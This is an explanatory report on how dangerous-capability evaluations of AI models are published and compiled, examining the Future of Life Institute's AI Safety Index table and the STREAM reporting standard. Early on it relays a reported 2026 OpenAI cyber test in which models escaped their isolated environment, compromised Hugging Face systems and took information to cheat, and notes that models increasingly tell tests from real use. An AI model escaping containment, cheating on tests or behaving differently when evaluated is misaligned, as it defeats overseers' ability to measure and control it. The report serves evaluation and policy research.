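# How dangerous-capability evaluations are reported in papers and model cards, and what a compiled index can show

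## What these evaluations are and where their results are published

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through work on a pathogen. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests, as do government institutes, non-profit testing groups and academics. Their results are scattered across research papers, company documents and institute reports. Several groups have tried to compile them into an index (a table, graded comparison or database), which requires working out which figures measure the same thing.

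*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test how capable a model is of causing extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to do so. The paper defines "extreme" as, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Evaluations can test ability on its own because a human can supply the intent. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned (acts against its developer's intentions). *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that a model can be misaligned without being dangerous. In July 2026, an OpenAI test of its models' cyber abilities also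 produced evidence about their inclinations. By the company's preliminary account, which CSIS relays, the models escaped the isolated test environment, compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat.

A tester sees only what a model does, so a model that refuses a task scores zero, just like one that cannot do it. Some developers therefore test a helpful-only model, a version they have trained without refusals. Testers also use elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance, for example by rewording the prompt or adding tools, attempts and computing budget. Even with both methods, testers can miss abilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* gives the example of GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting a model to reason in steps could significantly raise its performance. Bengio,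 Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that models now more often tell a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A high score therefore shows that a model has the ability, provided it did not cheat, but a low score may only show that the tester failed to find it.

### Four domains and the main types of test

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running). Most published tests fall into four broader domains. In cyber, a typical task gives the model access to a deliberately vulnerable server and asks it to retrieve a hidden string of text, an exercise called capture the flag. A biology or chemistry task might show the model a laboratory protocol with a mistake in it and ask why the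 experiment fails. Autonomy means working for long stretches without human help, and it includes AI research. A tester may give the model a few hours to train a small AI system to a better score. For persuasion, Google DeepMind built a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model must get an unsuspecting human partner to say a particular word.

Developers test for some dangerous capabilities more commonly than others. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the commonly tested domains as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber operations, and autonomous AI research. It adds that some developers also test for deception and for undermining human control. It does not list persuasion itself.

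The cheapest type of test is a question set, a fixed list of questions with a grading key. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites as well-known examples LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills, and WMDP, which tests biological, chemical and cyber security knowledge. Software can grade the answers, so testers can run a set on every new model. But knowing the answer to a question about a virus is not enough to grow one.

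In an agent task, the model has to reach a goal rather than answer a question. It works inside a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that lets it run commands, use tools and act over many steps. The score depends on whether the model reaches the goal, but also on the scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) describes this as conventional wisdom among people who test agents. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which used a single scaffold, notes in its limitations section that a custom scaffold and more elicitation effort can shift the result substantially, even with the same model and benchmark.

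In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists or security researchers test the model themselves and judge how much it would help an attacker. They can follow up a surprising answer, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow. However, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), expert red-teaming at OpenAI and Anthropic had no control groups, no randomisation and no statistical threshold fixed in advance.

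An uplift study compares participants who have access to a model with a control group who have only ordinary tools such as internet search, and gives everyone the same task. The result depends heavily on the task. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work. An index with a single column for "biology uplift" would treat writing a plan and doing the bench work as the same result.

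Cost partly explains which test a developer runs. The Frontier Model Forum outlines a sequence in which a developer can first check whether a new model outscores an older one that it has already judged safe. If it does, the developer tests whether the model removes bottlenecks, the steps that experts think hold attackers back. If the model removes those, the developer may simulate a large part of an attack from end to end. Developers often run these stages in parallel or out of order. The results inform the developer's safety framework, its published policy on severe risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. Developers describe these thresholds in terms of harm, such as significant help to people with basic technical training in making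 and using a biological weapon, so somebody has to decide which test score corresponds to each threshold.

### Papers, model reports and outside testers

An academic paper usually documents one test in depth, including how the researchers wrote the questions, who checked them, how people scored and what mistakes the models made. It does not change as new models come out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured the delay in papers that test language models in applied fields such as medicine, law and coding. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of model ability, the median paper's models were 10.45 points below the best model available at the time of testing, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure relies on estimated test dates, because only 18.4% of the full texts gave one. The median gap was 3.52 points among the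 746 papers that did, so the true lag may be much smaller. The audit did not focus on papers about dangerous capabilities, which may do better. Still, anyone compiling an index from academic papers should expect missing details, since only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on.

A model report is the document a developer publishes on a model's testing, under names such as model card, system card or safety report. It includes results for the newest model, which academic papers lack, and typically describes many tests briefly. The format developed from the model cards that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *EvalCards* (2025) observes that their template did not prescribe how to link each ability to the benchmark, prompts and metric behind the result.

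Current reports still vary on this point. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, cites OpenAI's report on its o3 model. That report gave results on ProtocolQA, a public question set about laboratory protocols, but OpenAI had changed the questions from multiple choice to open answers. OpenAI said the change made the test harder and more realistic. It also means that readers can't compare the o3 score with scores on the published version.

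Companies vary widely in how much they report. A comparison table in the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows that one developer reported cyber results from twelve attempts per task, self-improvement results often from a single attempt, and biology answers as the consensus of 32 attempts. The entries for other developers are "None mentioned" or "No tests reported". When a report was fuller, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) was able to note the test environment, the harness, the use of helpful-only versions, human baselines and the scores that would rule an ability in or out.

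Even a report on the newest model may cover more than one version of it. Developers save snapshots of a model during or after training, called checkpoints, and test several of them. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports results for the final deployed checkpoint "unless otherwise stated", but outside evaluators had an early snapshot for testing the model's refusals.

Those outside evaluators are the third source of results. They include the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and non-profits such as METR, which tests how well models work autonomously. They have no product to sell, but their weakness is limited access to models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outsiders have mostly tested checkpoints through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, though some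 have received helpful-only versions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that access is at the developer's discretion and has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. It also notes that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessments without naming who did them.

An outside tester's report may leave out what the developer did not show the tester, and sometimes what the developer asked the tester to remove. In March 2026, METR tried a closer arrangement, placing one staff member with Anthropic for three weeks to attack the company's systems for monitoring AI agents. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators in such reviews to keep editorial control and to state whether any redactions are material to the conclusions.

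### What a complete entry has to hold

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST still described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and Japan, published more detailed guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under this guidance, testers should record the model version and who served it, whether safeguards were on, the version of the evaluation, the reasoning effort, the number of trials, how they combined trials into a score, and the uncertainty. The guidance leaves agent tasks largely to other documents, so an index has to add the scaffold and tools. McCaslin and colleagues add the human baseline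 (how people score on the same test) and the result that would rule a dangerous ability in or out.

That comes to ten fields. The table fills them in for an invented Model M, which scores 62% on an invented cyber test.

| Field | Complete entry for Model M | What a blank leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkpoint | Snapshot of 3 March, six weeks before release | Whether the public has this version or a stronger one |
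| Safeguards | Off (helpful-only version) | Whether failures were refusals |
| Task set and version | 50 capture-the-flag tasks, version 2 | Whether an earlier version was easier or had faulty tasks |
| Scaffold and tools | Command line and Python, no internet | Whether better software would raise the score |
| Attempts and budget | Ten attempts per task, two million tokens (chunks of text) each | How much effort the score cost |
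| Scoring rule | Solved if any of the ten attempts finds the flag; average for one attempt, 34% | Whether 62% means reliable or occasional success |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 48% to 74% | Whether a gap between two models is noise |
| Human baseline | Eight security professionals, one attempt each, average 45% | Whether the tasks are hard |
| Threshold | 80%, at which the developer simulates a full attack | What the developer would do about the score |
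| Tester and date | Developer's own team, March | Who had an interest in the result, and how old it is |

If the row gives only "Model M, cyber, 62%", readers can't tell which version of the model was tested, how many tries it had at each task, or how hard the tasks were. The score could come from the released product, with its refusals in place and a single try at each task. That would be alarming, since the underlying ability is presumably higher still. It could also come from a research version that needed ten tries at tasks most professionals finish in an afternoon, which would be little cause for concern.

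The full row supports neither, and it also reverses the comparison suggested by a shorter row. If the row gave only the score and the human baseline, Model M would appear to beat the professionals by 62% to 45%. But the professionals had one attempt each, and the model averages 34% on one attempt. For assessing risk, success in ten attempts may matter more if an attacker can retry easily, which is a reason to report both figures.

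The uncertainty field also helps readers interpret the score. Model M solved 31 of 50 tasks, and with so few tasks, another model that scored 70% may be no better. The interval in the table reflects only the small number of tasks, but results also vary between repeated runs on the same task. Statisticians can separate these sources of variation, as NIST researchers did in another report on 22 models and three benchmarks. Here the whole interval lies below the 80% threshold, so the developer could reasonably stop testing this checkpoint with this scaffold and budget. Six more weeks of training or a larger token allowance might change that conclusion.

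A claim that a model is safe needs the same detail. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives a made-up example in which a model stays below a weapons-related threshold on 2,400 prompts. The example's scope statement lists a numbered launch-candidate checkpoint, relaxed refusals, disabled safety systems and no agent scaffold. If the statement omitted the relaxed refusals and disabled safety systems, a reader could not tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or refused to share it.

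Some results don't fit well in an index row. Expert red-teaming often produces no percentage. In an uplift study, the control group replaces the human baseline, and an index has to list the number of participants and their skill level instead of the number of attempts.

Other blanks are deliberate. Shevlane and colleagues warn that results, test questions and elicitation techniques can all help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave such sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement. An index therefore needs to distinguish details that a developer withheld on these terms from details that it never reported, because both look the same as blanks in a spreadsheet.

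## The AI Safety Index and its table of tests at nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) probably has the fullest cross-company table of dangerous-capability tests. The Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and China's DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Much of the index covers other subjects, such as whistleblowing policies and military contracts. The table of tests takes up five pages of an appendix.

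The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from model reports, research papers, benchmark results and news coverage. On 20 April they also sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but xAI, which had answered for earlier editions, did not. The staff relied on model reports for the table of tests, and the survey contributed little to it. The survey's largest block of questions was about whistleblowing, and its six questions on testing were about outside testers.

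Staff at the Future of Life Institute sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and passed it to seven outside experts, who gave each company a grade from A to F in each domain they reviewed. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six results to get an overall grade. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F.

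The grades reveal very little about the tests, so the appendix is a better source for readers interested in them. "Dangerous Capability Evaluations" is one of six indicators in the Risk Assessment domain, so it would determine about 3% of a company's overall grade if a reviewer weighted all six equally. Another reviewer might base the whole domain grade on it, and readers can't tell because individual grades are confidential. OpenAI leads the domain, although its column in the table has a gap and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's have none. The Institute credits OpenAI's broader set of tests and its range of outside testers. Anthropic and OpenAI have each fallen to a C+ for risk assessment from a B in the Winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), although both still report tests in every domain that the earlier table covered.

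### The table, domain by domain

The appendix has one column for each company's flagship model and one row for each domain. Reduced to whether the compilers found any tests, it looks like this:

| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests | Tests | Tests | Tests | Tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Tests | Tests | Tests | Tests | Not Mentioned |
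| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tests | Tests | Tests | Tests | Tests |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Tests | Tests | Tests | Tests (listed under AI research) | Not Mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Tests | Tests | Not Mentioned | Tests | Tests (listed under misalignment) |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One benchmark score | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned |
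| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned |

Five companies report tests in biology and chemistry, five in cyber, four in AI research, five in misalignment and three in manipulation. "Not Mentioned" fills 21 of the 45 cells, and most of those belong to four companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral account for 15 of the 21, and Z.ai for three more. The other five companies have three among their 25 cells.

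The Future of Life Institute's table lists nine biology and chemistry items for OpenAI, five for Anthropic and three for Meta. OpenAI's include 108 short-answer questions on laboratory protocols, with a human baseline from 19 people with PhDs, and a set of 52 protocols with three troubleshooting questions each. In one of Anthropic's items, nine biologists and two chemists red-teamed the model. Another tested whether the model could get dangerous DNA past the screening that synthesis companies use.

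But these totals aren't comparable. One of OpenAI's nine items is a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for breaking the model's safeguards, and another compares the model's knowledge with an earlier model's. Meta's three items are section headings, including "Overall Interpretation". The compilers cite 19 pages of Meta's report for its three items and eight pages of OpenAI's for its nine.

A count of tests also doesn't measure their difficulty. xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI count equally as reporting cyber tests, though some of their tests are harder than others. xAI's cell lists Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag challenges, and the cyber questions from WMDP. Anthropic also ran Cybench, and its model scored 96% on a subset of 35 challenges. The company considers nearly all tests of this type saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. It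 therefore added harder tests, such as turning crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. OpenAI had its model look for flaws in widely used software whose developers had hardened it against attack.

For AI research, only the developer can run some of the named tests. OpenAI used 41 real bugs from its own experiments and 20 internal problems that had each held up senior staff for at least a day. Google DeepMind used a public set of seven research tasks but left out two that need internet access. Anthropic's cell names several task-based tests, but the company based its formal decision on the overall growth in its models' abilities and a senior official's judgement, not on those tests. A reader who saw only the names of the tests would probably assume that they had determined the decision.

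The misalignment row combines tests of what a model can do with tests of what it tends to do, which Shevlane and colleagues kept separate. Google DeepMind's 15 challenges test whether a model could act unnoticed and how well it understands its own situation. xAI's two tests measure whether a model deceives or flatters users. Strictly speaking, only Google DeepMind's are dangerous-capability evaluations, so the figure of five companies overstates how many have tested for the same thing.

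The manipulation row is new in this edition, and one of its gaps seems to come from how the compilers filed the evidence. They wrote "Not Mentioned" for Meta in that row but listed tests of social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) in Meta's cyber cell. They then labelled that assessment "manipulation" on the next sheet of the appendix, which covers elicitation.

### The tested version and the released version

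The Future of Life Institute also recorded whether each company released the version it had tested. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai released the same version that went through their final round of safety tests. Google DeepMind modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round and described the changes in its documentation. The institute recorded nothing on this point for Grok 4.1, although xAI does address it in the card for the later Grok 4.20.

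Few compilations record whether the tested version of a model was the released one, which is the first thing a reader should ask about any score. The index lists the tested version of Z.ai's GLM-5 as the released one, but this is of almost no use because the compilers found no details of any biology or chemistry test of the model.

The record also covers only the developers' own final tests. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.7 for cyber abilities and an unreleased checkpoint for behaviour related to misalignment. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and the final launch candidates. An index that put outside testers' findings in the same column would need to note which model version each finding came from.

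Google DeepMind's column combines evidence from different generations of Gemini. In all five rows, the compilers cite a single page of the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card and take most of the detail from a longer report on its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. They mark this with an asterisk beside the model's name. The biology cell also includes preliminary results from a laboratory uplift trial. Elsewhere in the appendix, the compilers explain that participants in this trial used models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the cell headed "Gemini 3.1 Pro" contains evidence on three generations. On the sheet for uplift trials, the compilers treated the same trial as earlier work and wrote "Not Mentioned" for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

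Either choice is defensible. A trial on an older model is still evidence about a newer one, which is probably at least as capable, but it can't show that the newer model is safe. The strict rule makes the industry look worse than the loose one does, because the uplift sheet lists no trial of the model named in any company's column. Anthropic did run two trials on Claude Opus 4.6, the model before the one in the table.

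### What silence means

"Not Mentioned" means that the compilers found no report of a test. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company may have run a test without disclosing the result, or published it in a document that the compilers didn't use for the table. Something similar may explain Alibaba Cloud's misalignment cell, which reads "Not Mentioned" even though the index's summary credits the company with more transparent disclosure of "misalignment propensity" than its peers.

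The sheet on outside testing shows how a survey can help. Z.ai answered the survey and said that it had commissioned no external testing before release. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not answer, so the compilers could write only "No public mention", which leaves open whether those companies commissioned any. None of the 45 cells in the table of internal tests records a company saying that it did not run a test.

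A developer with reassuring results has good reason to publish them, so five empty cells for one company suggest that it did little testing. The need to keep dangerous details secret is a weak excuse, because a company can say that it tested for help with biological weapons without publishing the questions. But companies also work under different expectations. According to the index, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the risks of frontier AI, and Chinese developers may see little point in publishing for a foreign audience.

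Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's framework does not suit its approach to developing models, as reported in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its objection is somewhat reasonable for indicators that assume the developer runs the model itself, such as publishing the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its deployed model). The objection is much weaker for tests before release, since a company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

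The full cells need as much caution as the empty ones, because the compilers could not check what companies told them and had to assume that official reports were truthful. The Future of Life Institute calls this a significant limitation. The index depends heavily on that assumption. One of the next sheets records whether each company had independent experts verify its internal dangerous-capability tests, and all nine entries are "Not Mentioned".

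Outsiders ran their own tests on four of the nine models, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the index lists the testers as Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, which is useful because Google DeepMind has often left such names out. An outside test gives some protection against a false or careless report, but it doesn't confirm the company's own figures, and readers usually get the company's summary of the outsider's findings.

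### Deciding what counts as a test

Z.ai's cyber cell shows how much the totals depend on the compiler. The company's technical report on GLM-5 gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether an AI system can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Z.ai published the score as an achievement, and the compilers entered it in the table with a remark that it was unrelated to risk assessment.

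Anthropic also ran CyberGym, on 1,507 tasks, and its result appears in the same row as part of a risk assessment. The ability the benchmark measures is equally useful to an attacker in both cases. Six of the nine companies report cyber tests if the score counts and five if it doesn't, in which case "Not Mentioned" would fill 22 cells of the table rather than 21.

An index of company practice should leave out Z.ai's score, because Z.ai gave no sign of having considered what an attacker could do with the model, but an index of what models can do should include it. The score might even be a better guide to ability than one from a risk assessment. A company advertising its model wants the highest score it can get, whereas the Future of Life Institute itself warns that a company testing for danger has an incentive to choose lenient conditions.

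Including such scores would take the compiler much more work. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral may also have published benchmark results that bear on cyber attack or AI research, and the compiler would have to search for all of them to make the table fair. The compiler would also need a rule for deciding which ordinary benchmarks are relevant, since skill at fixing software presumably also helps a model attack it.

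### How the table changed and how quickly it aged

For the Winter edition, the Future of Life Institute compiled a table in November 2025 with eight companies and four rows. It had no Mistral column and no manipulation row. "Not Mentioned" appeared in 15 of its 32 cells, or 47%, the same share as in July (21 of 45), which makes it look as though nothing had changed.

That is a coincidence, because Mistral and the manipulation row together added ten of July's gaps. In the 32 cells that both editions share, the gaps fell from 15 to 12, if Z.ai's biology cell counts as a gap both times (in each edition it contains only a note that the tested version was the released one). Meta filled two of the three, in AI research and misalignment. The third is Z.ai's CyberGym score. Apart from Meta, no company began reporting on a domain that it had previously left out.

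| Domain | Companies reporting tests, November 2025 (of 8) | Companies reporting tests, July 2026 (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 5 | 5 |
| Cyber | 5 | 5, plus GLM-5's benchmark score |
| AI research | 3 | 4 |
| Misalignment | 4 | 5 |
| Manipulation | No row | 3 |

The counts also don't reflect changes within a cell. Meta was among the five companies reporting biology and chemistry tests in both editions. In November, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta's card for Llama 4 mentioned such tests without describing their scope or methods. By July, Meta had published its long report on Muse Spark. Anthropic also counts in both editions, although it ran no tests for chemical risk according to the earlier sheet. Anthropic has since brought in chemists, but the table doesn't show this because it combines biology and chemistry in one row.

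The July table was already out of date when it was published. Its evidence stopped on 3 June, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 later that month. The table covers Claude Opus 4.7, although the index's introduction discusses both Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos system, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations in April. xAI's column was also old, because it relies on a model card from November 2025.

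Other successors followed within weeks. *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter dated 21 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), covered the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Zvi's *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter, lists still newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* adds Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. At least six of the nine companies have therefore replaced or surpassed the model the index judged them by.

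This makes the table less useful as a guide to current models than as a record of company habits. Meta will probably keep testing for cyber risk after Muse Spark, but a conclusion that Muse Spark adds little to that risk may not hold for its successor. The tracker that iAfrica describes avoids part of the problem because Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs the same 17 benchmarks on many models itself. It doesn't have to wait for model reports or reconcile their methods. However, most of the benchmarks that iAfrica names measure how a model behaves or how easily people can manipulate it, rather than whether it could help to cause severe harm.

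### Two compilations of different scope

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked at products rather than models. They selected 30 widely used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, and tried to fill in 45 fields for each from public information up to the end of 2025. They found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Of the 240 fields on safety and evaluation, 135 were empty.

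These figures look far worse than the Future of Life Institute's, but Staufer and colleagues recorded only what developers had published about the agent itself and left out tests of the model inside it. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers have some of the fullest columns in the AI Safety Index. For example, Breeze, a tool from the software company HubSpot that lets businesses build their own agents, uses only OpenAI models. OpenAI's biology and cyber tests are therefore partly relevant to Breeze, but they don't appear in its entry.

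Leaving them out makes sense, because a model that is harmless in a chat window may do damage once its scaffold gives it access to a company's files. Only four of the agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. "Safety" here covers more than dangerous capabilities, including, for example, defences against hidden instructions on web pages and schemes for reporting security flaws.

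The Agent Index reports missing information more clearly than the AI Safety Index does. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they had found no public information, "None" when they had confirmed that something did not exist, and "Not applicable" when a field was irrelevant to the agent. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the team settled discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350 fields. The team also gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. Most of the uncertainty remains, because confirming that something does not exist usually requires an answer from the company.

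In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues synthesise the evidence in prose rather than in such a grid. The writing team had more than 30 people and guidance from over 100 experts. Panel members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations reviewed the draft, as did companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers kept full discretion over the content, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

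Prose can state findings that would not fit in a table cell, such as how companies responded to an uncertain test result. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Their report also separates documented harms from those that remain uncertain. But its chapters are organized by risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, rather than by developer, which makes it hard to look up whether a particular company tested a particular model.

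## How STREAM grades the detail in three model reports

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, grades how fully a model report describes a test. In the Future of Life Institute's table, by contrast, a bare section heading can fill the same cell as a full account. The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological ability.

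The first author, Tegan McCaslin, is independent. The other seven work at METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI, which studies how to govern AI. Luca Righetti of GovAI had already written a checklist for reports on such tests. The three lead authors expanded it separately, merged their drafts and revised the result using comments from 23 outside experts, some from AI companies.

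### Six categories and two levels of credit

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories. For each criterion, a report gets half a point if it meets the minimum and a full point if it also gives the further details listed. A report that meets only part of the minimum gets nothing. The table shows one criterion from each category.

| Category | Criteria | Example of a minimum | What full credit adds |
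|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability | The score ranges, the reasons for them, and whether the developer set them before the test |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the model answered | If these came from a longer test, its full length and how the developer chose them |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the developer tested, whether it is the released one, and whether it had its safeguards | If the developer tested only other versions, an estimate of how their ability differs |
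| Model performance | 3 | A measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval | The number of runs behind the result |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How much time and which resources the human participants had | How the developer motivated them and how long they actually took |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Which results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance |

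No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some depend on how it was run. If people graded the answers, three criteria cover their qualifications, their instructions and how often they agreed. If a model did the grading, three others cover which model it was, how it worked and whether anyone checked its marks. A developer that tested people as a baseline has to describe them, their scores and their working conditions, while one that didn't has to explain why and offer another point of comparison.

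STREAM gives credit only for information in the model report itself. If the report omits human expert scores that appear in a benchmark's original paper, the developer gets no credit for them, even though a reader could look them up. This is strict, but it saves readers from assembling the evidence themselves, and developers sometimes change a benchmark so much that the published human scores are no longer comparable.

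Developers can earn credit even for details they keep secret, if an independent party has seen those details and the report includes that party's statement. For example, a government institute could confirm that the developer tried hard to get past the model's safeguards, without revealing how.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, presumably every one that applies. They kept the half point to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

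### Full marks for a bad test

A STREAM grade measures how fully a developer describes a test, not how good the test was. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report can comply even if its tests and risk conclusions are "highly flawed", as long as outsiders could identify the flaws from the report. They warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe.

Suppose a developer uses a model to grade long answers about laboratory work and never compares its marks with an expert's. The developer can still get full credit on that criterion by admitting the omission and briefly explaining it, even though the marks could be badly wrong. A developer that has three biologists check every mark but forgets to report the check gets no credit. This makes sense for a reporting standard, because readers can discount an unchecked score only if they know that nobody checked it.

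A developer can likewise score well on its risk conclusion even if that conclusion is wrong. To do so, it has to state the conclusion, link it to the evidence, predict how the model's performance may improve over the next few months, and describe any notable disagreements among its staff.

STREAM notes that in OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the helpful-only version on two chemical and biological tests, even though a helpful-only model never refuses. It suggests that training a model not to refuse may also make it less capable. So a reader can't assume that a score is the most a model can do just because it came from a helpful-only version.

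### The three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, three of STREAM's authors used it to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). These were among the most detailed reports at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or had written too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the developers could not have written them to fit it.

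For most tests, two authors independently graded every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. Because time was short, only one author initially graded the Gemini report, but all three discussed it before agreeing on the grades. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the grades. The procedure is careful, but every grader had helped write the standard, so the study can't show whether other people would apply it the same way. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable observers could disagree with some of the grades.

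They count 23 criteria rather than 28, apparently because some sets of criteria are alternatives to each other. Counting the criteria for human graders and for a grading model as one set removes three, and counting the two sets on baselines as one removes two more.

At least one report earned full credit on eight of the 23 criteria, and another eight were met only partly. No report earned any credit on the other seven. The total of 16 combines the best parts of all three reports, and the reporting on individual tests generally met far fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its open-ended version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23, on questions from LAB-Bench. Google DeepMind's best was 5 of 19. These counts include partial credit, so the share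 of criteria that each company fully met may be lower.

OpenAI's two results come from the same document, so the level of detail depends on more than company policy. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, but it omitted the human scores that the other two reported. OpenAI used an easier format of the test, which may have hidden an improvement over o1. Each company could therefore improve its report by copying the others. Some of the missing facts, such as the number of questions, were already in the benchmarks' papers.

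Google DeepMind's low count is weak evidence that it tested less carefully than the others. The comparison left out uplift studies and expert red-teaming, which the first version of STREAM doesn't cover. Anthropic's report on Claude 4, for instance, described a controlled trial of how much AI helped people plan and acquire biological weapons. That trial may be more relevant to the risk than any of the question sets, but it had no effect on the grades.

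### What all three reports left out

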